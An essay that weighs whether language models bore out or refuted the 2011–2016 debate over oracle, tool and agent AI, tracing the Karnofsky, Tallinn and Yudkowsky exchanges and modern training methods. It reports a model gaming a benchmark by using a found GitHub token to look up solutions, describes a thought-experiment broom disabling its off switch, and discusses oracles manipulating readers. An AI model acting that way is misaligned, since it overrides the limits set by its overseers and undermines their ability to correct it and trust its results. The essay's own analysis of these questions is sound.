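# Did language models vindicate or refute the early dismissal of oracle and tool AI?

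## Oracles, tools, agents and how a language model is made

Oracle AI and tool AI are two proposals for using a very capable AI without letting it act on the world. An oracle only answers questions. A tool works out options and displays them, and a person decides what to do. Between 2011 and 2016, writers on the risks of advanced AI debated both proposals. Much of what they wrote opposed them, on the grounds that such systems would be unsafe or would soon give way to agents, which choose and carry out actions over many steps to bring about some outcome. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used an AI that mostly just answers, while AI companies have been turning the same kind of model into agents. People now cite these two developments as proof for opposite sides of the old argument.

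### One request, three systems

Suppose someone in Leeds has to be in Lisbon by Friday evening and can spend £250. An oracle answers the question of how to get there, perhaps by recommending a Thursday flight from Manchester and a train that connects with it. A tool finds the possible routes, scores each on price, time and number of changes, and lists them. The traveller can re-rank the list to put changes ahead of price, then decide whether to buy a ticket. An agent treats the request as a task to complete. It searches, chooses a flight and pays for it, and if the airline cancels on Thursday morning, it finds another.

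To a traveller, an oracle and a tool look much the same, since both leave the booking to a person. They differ in the process behind the output. In the early literature, an oracle was often a system with the goal of answering well, or one with possibly hostile goals that its builders kept confined while it answered. The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he had in mind software like Google Maps, which ranks possibilities and shows the ranking but has no goal of its own. Such a tool could get the route wrong, but it would have no reason to mislead the traveller, as an oracle with a goal might.

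Engineers today also use "tools" to mean software that a model can operate, such as a web browser. A model with many such tools is well on the way to being an agent, which is nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky meant by a tool.

### Agency by degrees

"Agent" is the least clearly defined of the three words. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace inconsistent uses of it in computer science back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still emphasise different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of software. A script that always searches, sorts by price and buys the cheapest seat might meet OpenAI's definition, but it would not meet Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus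 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tests for perception, planning, memory and execution. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) looks for a system that can split a goal into subtasks and carry out each one without human intervention.

It is more useful to ask how much agency a system has, and along which lines. For the Lisbon trip at least four things can vary, and a designer can set them more or less independently:

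| | Chat assistant with no other software | Assistant that searches, and asks before paying | Standing travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per request | One reply | A run of searches and page visits, then a purchase | Many, spread over weeks |
| Access to the world | Only through the person who reads the reply | The web, and a payment page once the traveller agrees | Browser, email and payment card |
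| How long the aim persists | Until the reply ends | Until there is a ticket | Until the traveller is home |
| Approval | The traveller does everything | The traveller confirms each purchase | None below a spending limit |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Even ChatGPT-3.5, which had only a chat window, gets 2, 2, 3 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later Anthropic model that could operate other software, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. The grades are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning behind the efficacy score matters for the argument over oracles. Only a system that can do nothing but observe scores 0 for efficacy. A chat assistant scores higher because it works in what the paper calls a mediated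 environment, where it changes the world through the people who read its answers and act on them.

How much a system does alone is also partly a choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can separate from capability. It takes one agent, with the same model, software and computer, through the same request at five levels that differ only in the user's role. Such a framework cannot settle whether developers will keep autonomy low once systems are capable of more.

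### What each stage of training rewards

Outsiders know little about how companies train their most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, in which the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents a family of six models together with their data, code and intermediate versions.

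A language model is first trained to predict text. At each position in an enormous body of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It then receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "hours" follows "the flight takes three", the penalty is about 0.7 for a model that gave "hours" a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for a model that gave it one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the total penalty. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, whether it would help a reader, or what anybody does after reading it. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained this way on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

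The result is a base model. Given the Lisbon request, it may well continue the text as a travel forum would, with another user's complaint about the same airline. Some researchers therefore describe a base model as a simulator that can produce the behaviour of many characters, some of them agents, without being an agent itself.

By 2026 the training text has changed, even for some models still trained only to predict it. After the main run, the *K2-Horizon* developers continue with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. From the start of this phase, the data include agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI using software to finish a task. Part of what the model learns to predict is therefore an agent's next move.

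The next stage is training as an assistant, which produces a chat-trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, briefly describes the process. Developers first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text is narrower in range and better in quality. Developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The score is based on the text of the answer, so an itinerary that merely reads well can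 earn the same rating as one that would get the traveller to Lisbon, unless the rater checks the timetable.

RL on tasks with checkable results scores the outcome of the model's work rather than its answer. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team trained specialist versions in five areas, including web search and business software, and then merged them into one. In the software exercises, the model works inside a live copy of a database while another language model plays the customer and answers its questions. At the end, a program checks the state of the database, and a further model grades what the program cannot. In a flight-booking exercise of this type, the program would check whether the right seat is booked under the right name.

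The arithmetic shows how far back the credit reaches. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, 128 of them in the software exercises, and attempt i gets a final score r_i. Its weight in the update is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Attempts that score above the group average have a positive weight, and the update makes the tokens the model wrote in them more likely. Below-average attempts have a negative weight, which makes the model's tokens less likely. The developers discard any group in which every attempt scored the same, and they do not train on text that the database or the customer supplied. A single score at the end of an above-average attempt therefore reinforces everything the model did in it, the early search as much as the final purchase. There are small deductions for malformed or repeated commands, but the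 score depends mostly on the outcome.

Some checkable tasks don't involve acting on anything. One of the five specialists trained on single-turn problems in subjects such as mathematics and science, and another trained partly on factual questions that it could decline to answer. On a question that had an answer, a correct reply earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining 0.25, so guessing was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded one in four. On questions the model should decline, only declining earned points. This training is close to the early picture of an oracle whose goal is to answer well, so RL by itself does not distinguish an oracle from an agent.

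Passing an automatic check also doesn't guarantee that a model did the task as intended. The team audited its finished model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests AI on tasks at a live command line. Of 500 attempts that passed the check, a judging model flagged 24 for exploiting something in the test environment. In one, the model accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, and looked up the benchmark's solution there. These attempts were part of an evaluation, but training with a reward based on the same check would have reinforced those 24 attempts along with the legitimate ones.

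The same test gives some evidence of how much of an agent's conduct comes from outcome rewards and how much from imitation. The largest model passed 37.8% of attempts before any RL, 46.1% after it, and 70.2% after a final round of training on demonstrations. Before that final round, it often got stuck sending repeated interrupts when the terminal stalled. These loops appeared in 12.9% of attempts before RL and 11.6% after it. The final demonstrations showed an agent waiting instead, and the loops almost disappeared. The comparison is unfavorable to RL, which had not trained on tasks of this sort. On a banking customer-service test that its RL did target, the relevant specialist's score rose from 11.0% to 24.0%. Still, the family's 32-billion-parameter model had no RL stage and passed 62.6% on Terminal-Bench. It learned from demonstrations that mostly came from two other companies' models,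 so it may have indirectly picked up some habits those models got from RL. Even so, a system can become a fairly competent agent by predicting what agents do.

The last part is a scaffold, which is ordinary program code and so involves no training signal. The program sends the model the request and a list of available software. The model replies with text that names a command, the program runs the command and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. The scaffold also handles the traveller's approval. A programmer can have the code stop and ask before it makes a purchase, or can leave that step out. The model's weights are the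 same either way, but its habits may differ, because developers run much of the RL inside scaffolds.

### What "vindicated" could mean

The claim that language models vindicated oracle or tool AI could mean at least five things. It could mean that passive systems proved possible, because someone built a capable AI that only answers. It could also mean that they proved useful, because answers alone help people a good deal with their work, or that they proved safe. A fourth meaning is that they proved stable, staying passive as they grew more capable and not acquiring aims of their own in training. The fifth is that people chose to build passive systems.

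Whether an oracle or tool AI is possible, useful, safe and able to compete with agents are separate questions. One example is enough to show that it is possible, and a chat window with no software attached is a fair candidate. Showing that it is safe takes much more, and "safe" has more than one meaning. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people can misuse even a well-behaved oracle or tool. A design could also be possible, useful and safe and still lose to agents, for example because travellers would rather have an agent fill in their booking forms. Early critics would then have been right that agents would win in the market, but wrong about whether a useful and safe oracle or tool could be built.

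The two claims most easily confused are that passive systems are *stable* and that they are *chosen*. Suppose a company trains a chat assistant on thousands of booking exercises and gives it a browser. People are then choosing passive systems less often, but this doesn't show whether such systems are stable, because the company deliberately made the assistant an agent. Evidence that passive systems drift into agency would have to come from a model whose makers kept training it only to answer.

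The early argument was largely about machines far more intelligent than any person, so a harmless chatbot from 2023 is stronger evidence that passive systems are possible and useful than that they would be safe at that level.

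## What was actually predicted between 2011 and 2016

The early argument about oracle and tool AI grew out of donors' repeated requests that GiveWell evaluate the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation built around the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff expected that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outthinks people at everything that matters, would pursue whatever goal its builders gave it, and that a slightly wrong goal could kill everyone. They wanted to work out in advance how to specify a safe goal, a problem Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, asked why such a machine had to pursue a goal at all.

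### The 2011 emails

He asked the question on 10 May 2011, in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited version of the call and six weeks of follow-up emails.

On the phone, Karnofsky reasoned that if a computer can calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers can have it report the answer and do nothing more. Tallinn worried that the calculation itself could be dangerous, because a powerful enough system might turn the planet's matter into computing hardware to work out the answer or check it.

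By email, Tallinn sorted such oracles into three kinds. If an oracle could not foresee the effects of changes to its own code, it would not be much more powerful than its makers. If it could foresee them and went ahead with the changes, it would set off a runaway process of self-improvement. If it could do so but held back, it would be safe only until somebody connected it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. Karnofsky answered that nothing needed to hold the oracle back, because he was imagining a program like this:

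```
$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The first line predicts the consequences of an action, and the second prints the prediction. Tallinn accepted that such a program might have no drive to improve itself, but said it was still unstable. His example was a master program that repeatedly queries the oracle for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends whatever the oracle returns. The master program needs no intelligence of its own, since the oracle supplies all of it. Present-day agent scaffolds have much the same structure.

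Karnofsky answered this with his remark about Google Maps. The program does not drive the car unless someone manages to hook the car up as a "master", which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He was predicting that this would be hard to engineer and that people would not want to do it. He gave up most of the first prediction within two weeks. When Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a loop that used the predictor to maximise some goal, Karnofsky wrote "Probably though not definitely". He still doubted whether a program that could only send data would accomplish as much as a well-funded human being.

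In the meantime he had written out a fuller version of the tool. In mathematical form it finds

a* = the action a in A that maximises U(f(a, D)),

and then reports a*. For the trip to Lisbon, D is the stock of timetables and fares, and A is the set of possible routes. The function f predicts when each route would get the traveller there and what it would cost, and U scores that outcome against what the traveller asked for. Karnofsky thought f was the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which part was dangerous.

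Tallinn chose f, the prediction function. He asked what would guarantee that the computation had no harmful side effects if someone gave the system a very hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt. The system might contain powerful subsystems working towards an answer, he argued, and might understand physics better than people do. He later said they had swept every potential problem under the rug of the prediction function. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions all the time without performing them, and that a computer doing the same would just be applying a formula to data.

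Neither could settle the point, because nobody had an f to examine. Karnofsky expected researchers to get one by working out how humans predict things and running the same process on better hardware. He doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence, because the learner seemed to need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. Language models were developed in neither of these ways, and their makers do not understand them in the way Karnofsky assumed they would.

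Tallinn also asked about rivalry. If several groups each had such a system, they would be under pressure to cut its idle time, such as time spent waiting for a person to respond. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first group to switch its system on could use its plans to develop weapons and take control before anyone else caught up. He thought even a greedy owner would have no reason to let the system act for itself. He feared the person using the tool more than the tool itself, and for that reason called the tool "an enormously dangerous entity".

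By June, Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that the tool was possible in principle, that a malicious owner could do great harm with it, and that somebody could probably turn it into an agent. They still disagreed about what people would do. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to be of the Google Maps kind, and thought people would connect it to something that acts only once they were very confident that this was safe. Tallinn restated this position as a probability above 99% that the first AGI would be such a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view but might be close enough. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%.

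### Karnofsky's 2012 essay

A year later Karnofsky made the distinction public as one of his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors. He first argued that building an agent with a supposedly Friendly goal was reckless. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans that nobody can test along the way usually fail. He offered tools as the safer alternative.

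He described both kinds of system as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. The agent's second step is "Execute Action A". If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which second step to write. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers, but it could instead have shown its top candidates with a score beside each.

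From this he concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software could run as a tool and usually did, and that software was steadily becoming better than people in new fields. He also thought intelligence involved considering possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them, though he said he was not highly confident of this. Strictly, his conclusion only puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AGI to be an agent to explain why it would differ from other software. In the 2011 emails he had gone further and made a forecast.

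Karnofsky answered three objections he had heard. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself and so would have to be an agent. He replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. The second was that scoring the options might require gathering data, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and that people could give it more freedom to collect data as each step proved reliable. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He did not deny this, but wrote that such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would not use a theory of Friendliness even if they had one, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

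The third answer only weakly supports reading the essay as a forecast that tools would prevail. It treats the builder of an agent as a reckless exception and leaves out ordinary companies that build agents because customers will pay for them. Readers noticed this at the time. On LessWrong, the forum where Karnofsky posted the essay, one commenter in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed to self-driving cars, trading algorithms and airplane autopilots. The commenter wrote that people would hand more and more over to such systems because they are faster and more capable, and that tools would not remain just tools for long.

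Karnofsky complained that the institute's writers had assumed, without arguing for it, that any AGI would be an agent. The closest he could find to an argument was an earlier passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Yudkowsky's reason was that it has to choose what to learn, how to interpret its data and which of countless possible answers to select. Karnofsky found this vague. Ordinary software also picks good answers out of enormous numbers of bad ones without wanting anything.

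### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered on LessWrong within a few months that tool AI might turn out to be the right proposal. He thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build a smarter-than-human oracle that never improved itself. He objected to the idea that tool AI was simple, or so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it.

Yudkowsky began with the skills needed to build each kind of system. Karnofsky had suggested that the institute's work on Friendly AI would be wasted if tools were the best route. Tallinn had not really disputed this, but Yudkowsky did. He argued that a planning oracle and an agent would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside, because both need a predictive model of the world and both need to locate the user within it. Leaving out self-modification would remove one part of the work, but he would hire nearly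 the same team for the rest.

Most of the reply is about difficulties that the word "tool" hides. Karnofsky's program runs through every possible action, which no real program can do. If a plan has 100 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10^100 plans, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A real planner searches a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so its answer depends on which plans its search can easily reach as well as on the user's goal.

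Copying human prediction onto faster hardware would not be enough either. People needed about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer. Nobody can do that with inborn planning ability alone, and those who managed it invented a new procedure and ran it on computers. To outdo humanity at such problems, an oracle would have to do original research and write its own programs. It would then be much closer to the powerful, inventive system that worried the institute than to a route planner.

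He thought the command that reports the answer was as hard as the rest. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence to cure a cancer, people may be unable to check that the resulting protein will fold as promised. The designer might then require that explanations be understandable. To meet that requirement, the program has to model the reader and choose its words by their predicted effect on the reader's beliefs. For the Lisbon traveller, it would have to rank the flights and also work out which way of presenting them leaves the traveller with an accurate picture. Choosing words this way is a form of planning aimed at a person, and if the measure of success is slightly wrong, the program could score better by manipulating that person.

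This is Yudkowsky's strongest point against the two-step picture, because it makes explaining, the step that was supposed to replace acting, a kind of action. But it applies only to a system that chooses its explanations by predicting their effects. Google Maps, by contrast, draws the same kind of line on the same kind of map for everybody. Yudkowsky did not show that every very capable system would have to choose explanations by their predicted effects, and in a later comment he allowed that an oracle whose thoughts people could read directly was conceivable, though hard to build.

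He then turned to the charge of negligence. He pointed out that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not arrived at tool AI as the obvious solution, that the leading textbook of the day had not either, and that other writers each had an obvious solution of their own. He also challenged Karnofsky's picture of software, arguing that people notice the programs that advise them but most code never makes a suggestion to anyone. Computers reallocate memory without a user's permission, a car's stability control makes corrections without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders far faster than a person could read them. More often than not, he thought, consulting a person takes too much time or effort or adds too little. This was a direct argument against tools as the default, and it rested on ordinary practical tradeoffs rather than a race for world domination.

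Finally, he argued that choosing between tools and agents is itself a job for specialists, because someone has to work out how much passing a plan through a human reduces the risk. He admitted that he had tried to state this precisely and had not got far.

To make the question more precise, Karnofsky asked in the comments whether a workable approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future sensory input, by combining every program that could have produced its input so far. Each program may represent the world in a different way, or in a way no person would recognise, so a user who wanted to know what a plan would do to a city would find no variable for the city. Karnofsky countered that programmers had dealt with such problems before. He said he could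 not read a dump of Google Maps' internal calculations either, but the route map made its predictions clear enough to use. By the end of the exchange, the question was whether AGI would be like other software in this respect.

Some commenters objected that Yudkowsky had answered a narrower proposal than Karnofsky's. They said Karnofsky had pointed to a vast range of possible tools, and Yudkowsky had shown that a few at the extreme end would be dangerous. The Rubik's Cube argument does not apply to Google Maps, which exists and does no original research. Another commenter said that there is a large gap between an interesting tool and one that outdoes all of humanity, and that automated theorem provers had already, without rewriting themselves, found results people had missed.

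The charge is half right. Karnofsky had proposed tool mode for an AGI, and his emails described a system that could design superweapons, so Yudkowsky was responding to a system as powerful as the one Karnofsky had proposed. But the commenters had noticed that hardly anyone was discussing systems much more general than Google Maps and much less powerful than the machine in the thought experiment, a range that later included the first chat assistants.

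### The 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, to discuss the organisation's strategy. Amodei, by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there, also attended. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript. Amodei's part in the discussion is relevant here because he went on to run a company that sells both chat assistants and agents.

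Amodei started from Google Maps, which keeps so little information between requests that a user can shut it down, restart it a mile further on and get a fresh route. He suggested keeping an AI's stored state as small as possible, and perhaps limiting how many rounds of advice and response it could have with people before its designers changed it substantially. He said this would not rule out manipulation but would leave less room for it. Yudkowsky objected that whatever caused the manipulation the first time would cause it again after a restart. Amodei then proposed a different test. He thought the danger lay in an AI whose plans include the human's reactions to what it tells them.

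Steinhardt described a system that understands English as well as people do, turns a question into a logical form, consults a large database and answers. He said Amodei thought this "a pretty plausible thing that we will build". MIRI's summary of the disagreements, published with the consent of all five participants, also records both men as finding such an oracle "relatively plausible". Steinhardt's description fits the outward behaviour of a chat assistant quite well, although a language model has no such database and no separate step of logical translation.

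Amodei put it more carefully, saying that a system could have a very goal-like process inside it while at the top level it was "not really conceiving of itself as doing much more than printing out an answer". Yudkowsky did not know how to build such a system, and low-level goals without high-level goals made no sense to him. Asked about an oracle with no goals at all, he said "maybe", but thought it would take 50 years more work than Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together and did not see how a system without goals could help with its own design. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers.

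Amodei noticed that this differed from his understanding of Yudkowsky's position. He summed up their disagreement as being about how long a goal-free oracle would take to build and how hard it would be, and Yudkowsky accepted that such a system would be safe but hard to make. If a 2022 chat assistant counts as that oracle, the estimate of 50 extra years was badly wrong. But Yudkowsky was talking about a complete mind built without AI help and with nothing goal-directed anywhere inside it. Judging whether a chat-trained model meets the last condition requires evidence about such models, which did not exist at the time.

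Amodei and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the off switch. Amodei said that people who are only asking questions can always shut the system down. Yudkowsky asked what they should do if the system answered that shutting it down would lead to nanobots consuming the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should shut it down anyway, unless they had very high confidence in its honesty and values. He was relying on people to notice and reject bad plans, but Yudkowsky doubted that they would, because the explanations would grow too long to follow. Yudkowsky imagined people asking an oracle to help cure malaria and receiving a design for a protein laboratory that included a small AI labeled as an efficiency enhancer. Amodei expected a system that displayed its predictions to reveal something like that, and called the difficulty of making an AI's reasoning transparent the "linchpin" of the debate.

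### Karnofsky's second thoughts

Three years later, Karnofsky had moved some way towards his opponents. He announced the shift in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and explained it at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he helped to lead.

Part of the change was in his view of AI researchers. He had assumed that they ignored the institute because they had good counterarguments, and had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he saw no AI researcher use that argument against it.

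The rest was technical. He had learned more about reinforcement learning and thought it might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Reinforcement learning combined with deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. He had known of both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. He did not abandon the tool approach, but he now saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

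His revision is good evidence of how the field looked in 2016, when the most exciting systems learned by playing games, but poor evidence about what came next. Within a few years the most general AI systems were models trained to predict text, and developers applied reinforcement learning to them afterwards.

### Six claims to grade

The debate contains at least six claims that a reader can now check separately, and some people held several of them.

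1. Tools will be the default form of advanced AI. Karnofsky forecast this in 2011, and in 2012 defended the milder view that it was the right starting assumption. Tallinn thought the forecast very improbable, and Yudkowsky argued that most software does not work by advising people. Karnofsky himself was less sure by 2016.

2. Planning can be kept apart from acting. This was Karnofsky's central technical claim, and he admitted to some doubt about it. Amodei held a related view, that a system with goal-like processes inside could still do no more than print answers. Yudkowsky answered that a system which explains its plans well is already planning how to affect its reader.

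3. Oracles have hidden failure modes. Tallinn and Yudkowsky both held this, and they had in mind failures such as harmful side effects of the computation and answers that manipulate the person who asked. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question, but saw no reason for it to deceive.

4. A tool is easily turned into an agent. Tallinn held this from the start. Karnofsky came to think it probably true as a matter of engineering, but denied that sensible people would want to do it before they were confident it was safe.

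5. Agents will win in the market. Gwern Branwen gave this claim its full form in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Tallinn's remark about idle time and Yudkowsky's about the cost of human advice both point the same way.

6. Agents will also be more intelligent than tools. This too is Branwen's claim. Yudkowsky held something close to it when he said that a system without goals could not help to design itself. Karnofsky's 2016 point was a different one, that agents might be easier to build, and an agent could be easier to build without being any cleverer.

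## The case that language models vindicated tool AI

By early 2023, anyone with a web browser could use something close to the prediction program that Karnofsky and Tallinn had argued about in 2011. ChatGPT could explain a diagnosis, draft a contract or find a bug in a program, and after each reply it did nothing until someone typed again. People who believe Karnofsky won the argument begin by pointing out that broad competence arrived first in a system that answers and then stops, and that nobody had given it an explicit goal to maximise.

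They also think the order was no accident. Developers got that competence by training a model to predict text, and a program can predict text without wanting anything from its reader. The computer scientist Boaz Barak called such a model an "intelligence forklift", a machine that adds to its operator's strength and has no goals of its own. On this view, anyone who expects AGI to be an agent bears the burden of proof, as Karnofsky held in 2012.

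Karnofsky's tool would have scored possible actions with a formula and shown the best ones for a person to compare. A chat assistant has no such formula and usually gives one fluent answer without scores. Karnofsky therefore deserves more credit for expecting a passive system than for describing how it would work.

### Grading the predictions in 2023

Eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether anyone could now judge the two sides of the debate. They had seen GPT-4 and the first scaffolds, such as those built with LangChain, a library for chaining model calls, but no agent that could do long tasks reliably.

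The person who opened the discussion credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom" so early, but said Branwen's forecast seemed to be holding up better, because developers were already turning the new models into agents as fast as they could.

Another participant thought both sides were "fairly wrong". A single system had turned out to be useful for far more things than the tool camp would have predicted, yet it was also "extremely non-agentic", and the participant would have expected such general ability to require agency. After rereading Karnofsky's essay, the participant softened this judgment. Karnofsky had argued only that AGI need not be an agent, which seemed to fit the world of 2023, although the participant thought AI would probably become agentic later.

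A third participant saw no vindication, arguing that the default path led to the kind of agent MIRI had feared and that only coordination among developers would prevent it. They said they would be wrong if, in five years and without such coordination, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without a person in the loop, and could not keep learning while in use. The five years run until 2028, but the second condition has already failed, since Anthropic's models could work for hours without supervision by mid-2026, according to its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

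"Extremely non-agentic" fairly described the systems people used in 2023, but it is now out of date. Karnofsky's 2012 essay holds up better to this change than his 2011 emails, because he predicted only in the emails that people would be slow to connect a tool to anything that acts.

### The cauldron

One argument in the 2023 discussion concerned a story that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used in 2017 to explain why AI is hard to control. In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the workshop. Soares treated the broom as a machine that maximises a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not.

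The broom can never be certain of success, so it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose it is 99% sure after an ordinary trip to the well and would be 99.9% sure if it kept pouring. It keeps pouring, because a wet floor doesn't lower its score. Suppose also that there is a chance q that Mickey will switch it off before the cauldron is full. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is (1 − q) × 0.999. If it disables the switch first, its expected score is 0.999, which is higher whenever q is above zero. So it disables the switch, even though nobody mentioned switches and it doesn't fear being turned off.

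A designer might add a second objective of being suspended on command. Soares listed three requirements for combining the two objectives well. An operator must be able to switch the system between them, the system must have no incentive to influence which one is active, and it must have an incentive to avoid accidentally breaking the switching mechanism. MIRI had found no way to meet all three at once.

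The participant who revived the story in 2023 asked whether anyone doubted that developers could soon put a language model into a robot and tell it, in plain English, to fill the cauldron. The robot would use ordinary common sense. It would not flood the room or hurt anyone, and it would stop if asked. ChatGPT already handled most requests in this way. Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

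1. A person who asks for a full cauldron also wants a great deal that goes unsaid, such as a dry floor and the ability to call the job off.
2. Soares's broom goes wrong because its designer had to write all of this into a score and left most of it out.
3. A chat-trained model has no handwritten score of this kind. It has learned from human text what people mean by such requests, and its later training taught it to respond accordingly.
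4. If it were hard to point any generally intelligent system at a common-sense goal, GPT-4 should already have shown many "dumb-looking" failures from taking instructions too literally. Mostly it did not.
5. Giving a capable AI a sensible goal is therefore about as hard as stating the goal in plain English, and the earlier worry was overstated.

Nobody in the debate disputes the first step. The second is also sound, and the participant who made the argument accepted it, calling the story a good reason never to build a maximiser with a handwritten goal. Another participant explained the third step by pointing out that a chat assistant first learns to imitate how people use language. People normally hear "fill the cauldron" as a request that a reasonable amount of water will satisfy, not as a demand for the highest achievable probability of a full cauldron.

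The argument is vulnerable at its fourth step, which assumes that the failures Soares had in mind would show up early, in a milder form. That assumption is reasonable for failures of understanding. It is less reasonable for a system that understands what its user wants but pursues something else, because a weak system of that kind might gain nothing by misbehaving. The participant conceded that worries about deception and the pursuit of power remained. Someone else added that a program with a written score is in one way easier to predict than ChatGPT, which may pick up agency and deception from its training text without anyone asking for them.

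### Understanding a request and caring about it

Critics of the cauldron argument reply that nobody doubted a very intelligent machine would understand people, and that the question was whether it would care. Zack Davis, a regular contributor to LessWrong, presented this debate in his 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, in which a character called Simplicia makes the optimistic case and one called Doomimir makes the pessimistic one. GPT-4 was already available when he wrote it.

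Simplicia offers a transcript in which a user tells GPT-4 that it must be shut down so that its goals can be adjusted, and GPT-4 agrees. Doomimir answers that the worry was never that a superintelligence would misunderstand human values: "The genie knows, but doesn't care." He says GPT-4 is playing a part and would play a cat just as readily if instructed to. Simplicia accepts this but thinks that playing the part is what gets tasks done. She points to SayCan, a robot system in which a language model turns "I spilled something" into finding a sponge, picking it up and bringing it over. The model got that plan from the way people clean up spills, and nothing in it resembles an all-out search for the highest score.

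Doomimir's best reply is a thought experiment in which someone captures an intelligent alien and makes her act in a play. She could learn every line of an obedient character, and her performance would reveal nothing about what she will do after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had drives of her own before she learned the script, whereas a language model starts as random numbers and becomes what it is through training on human text.

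To show that training can produce what it appears to produce, Simplicia cites a very small neural network trained on 80% of the possible sums on a clock face with 59 hours. It learned a procedure that also gave the right answers for the other 20%. In *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue with the same characters, she adds an example from image recognition. When developers harden a classifier against doctored pictures, the pictures that still fool it also affect what people see. She asks why steady progress of this sort should not count as progress on aligning AGI.

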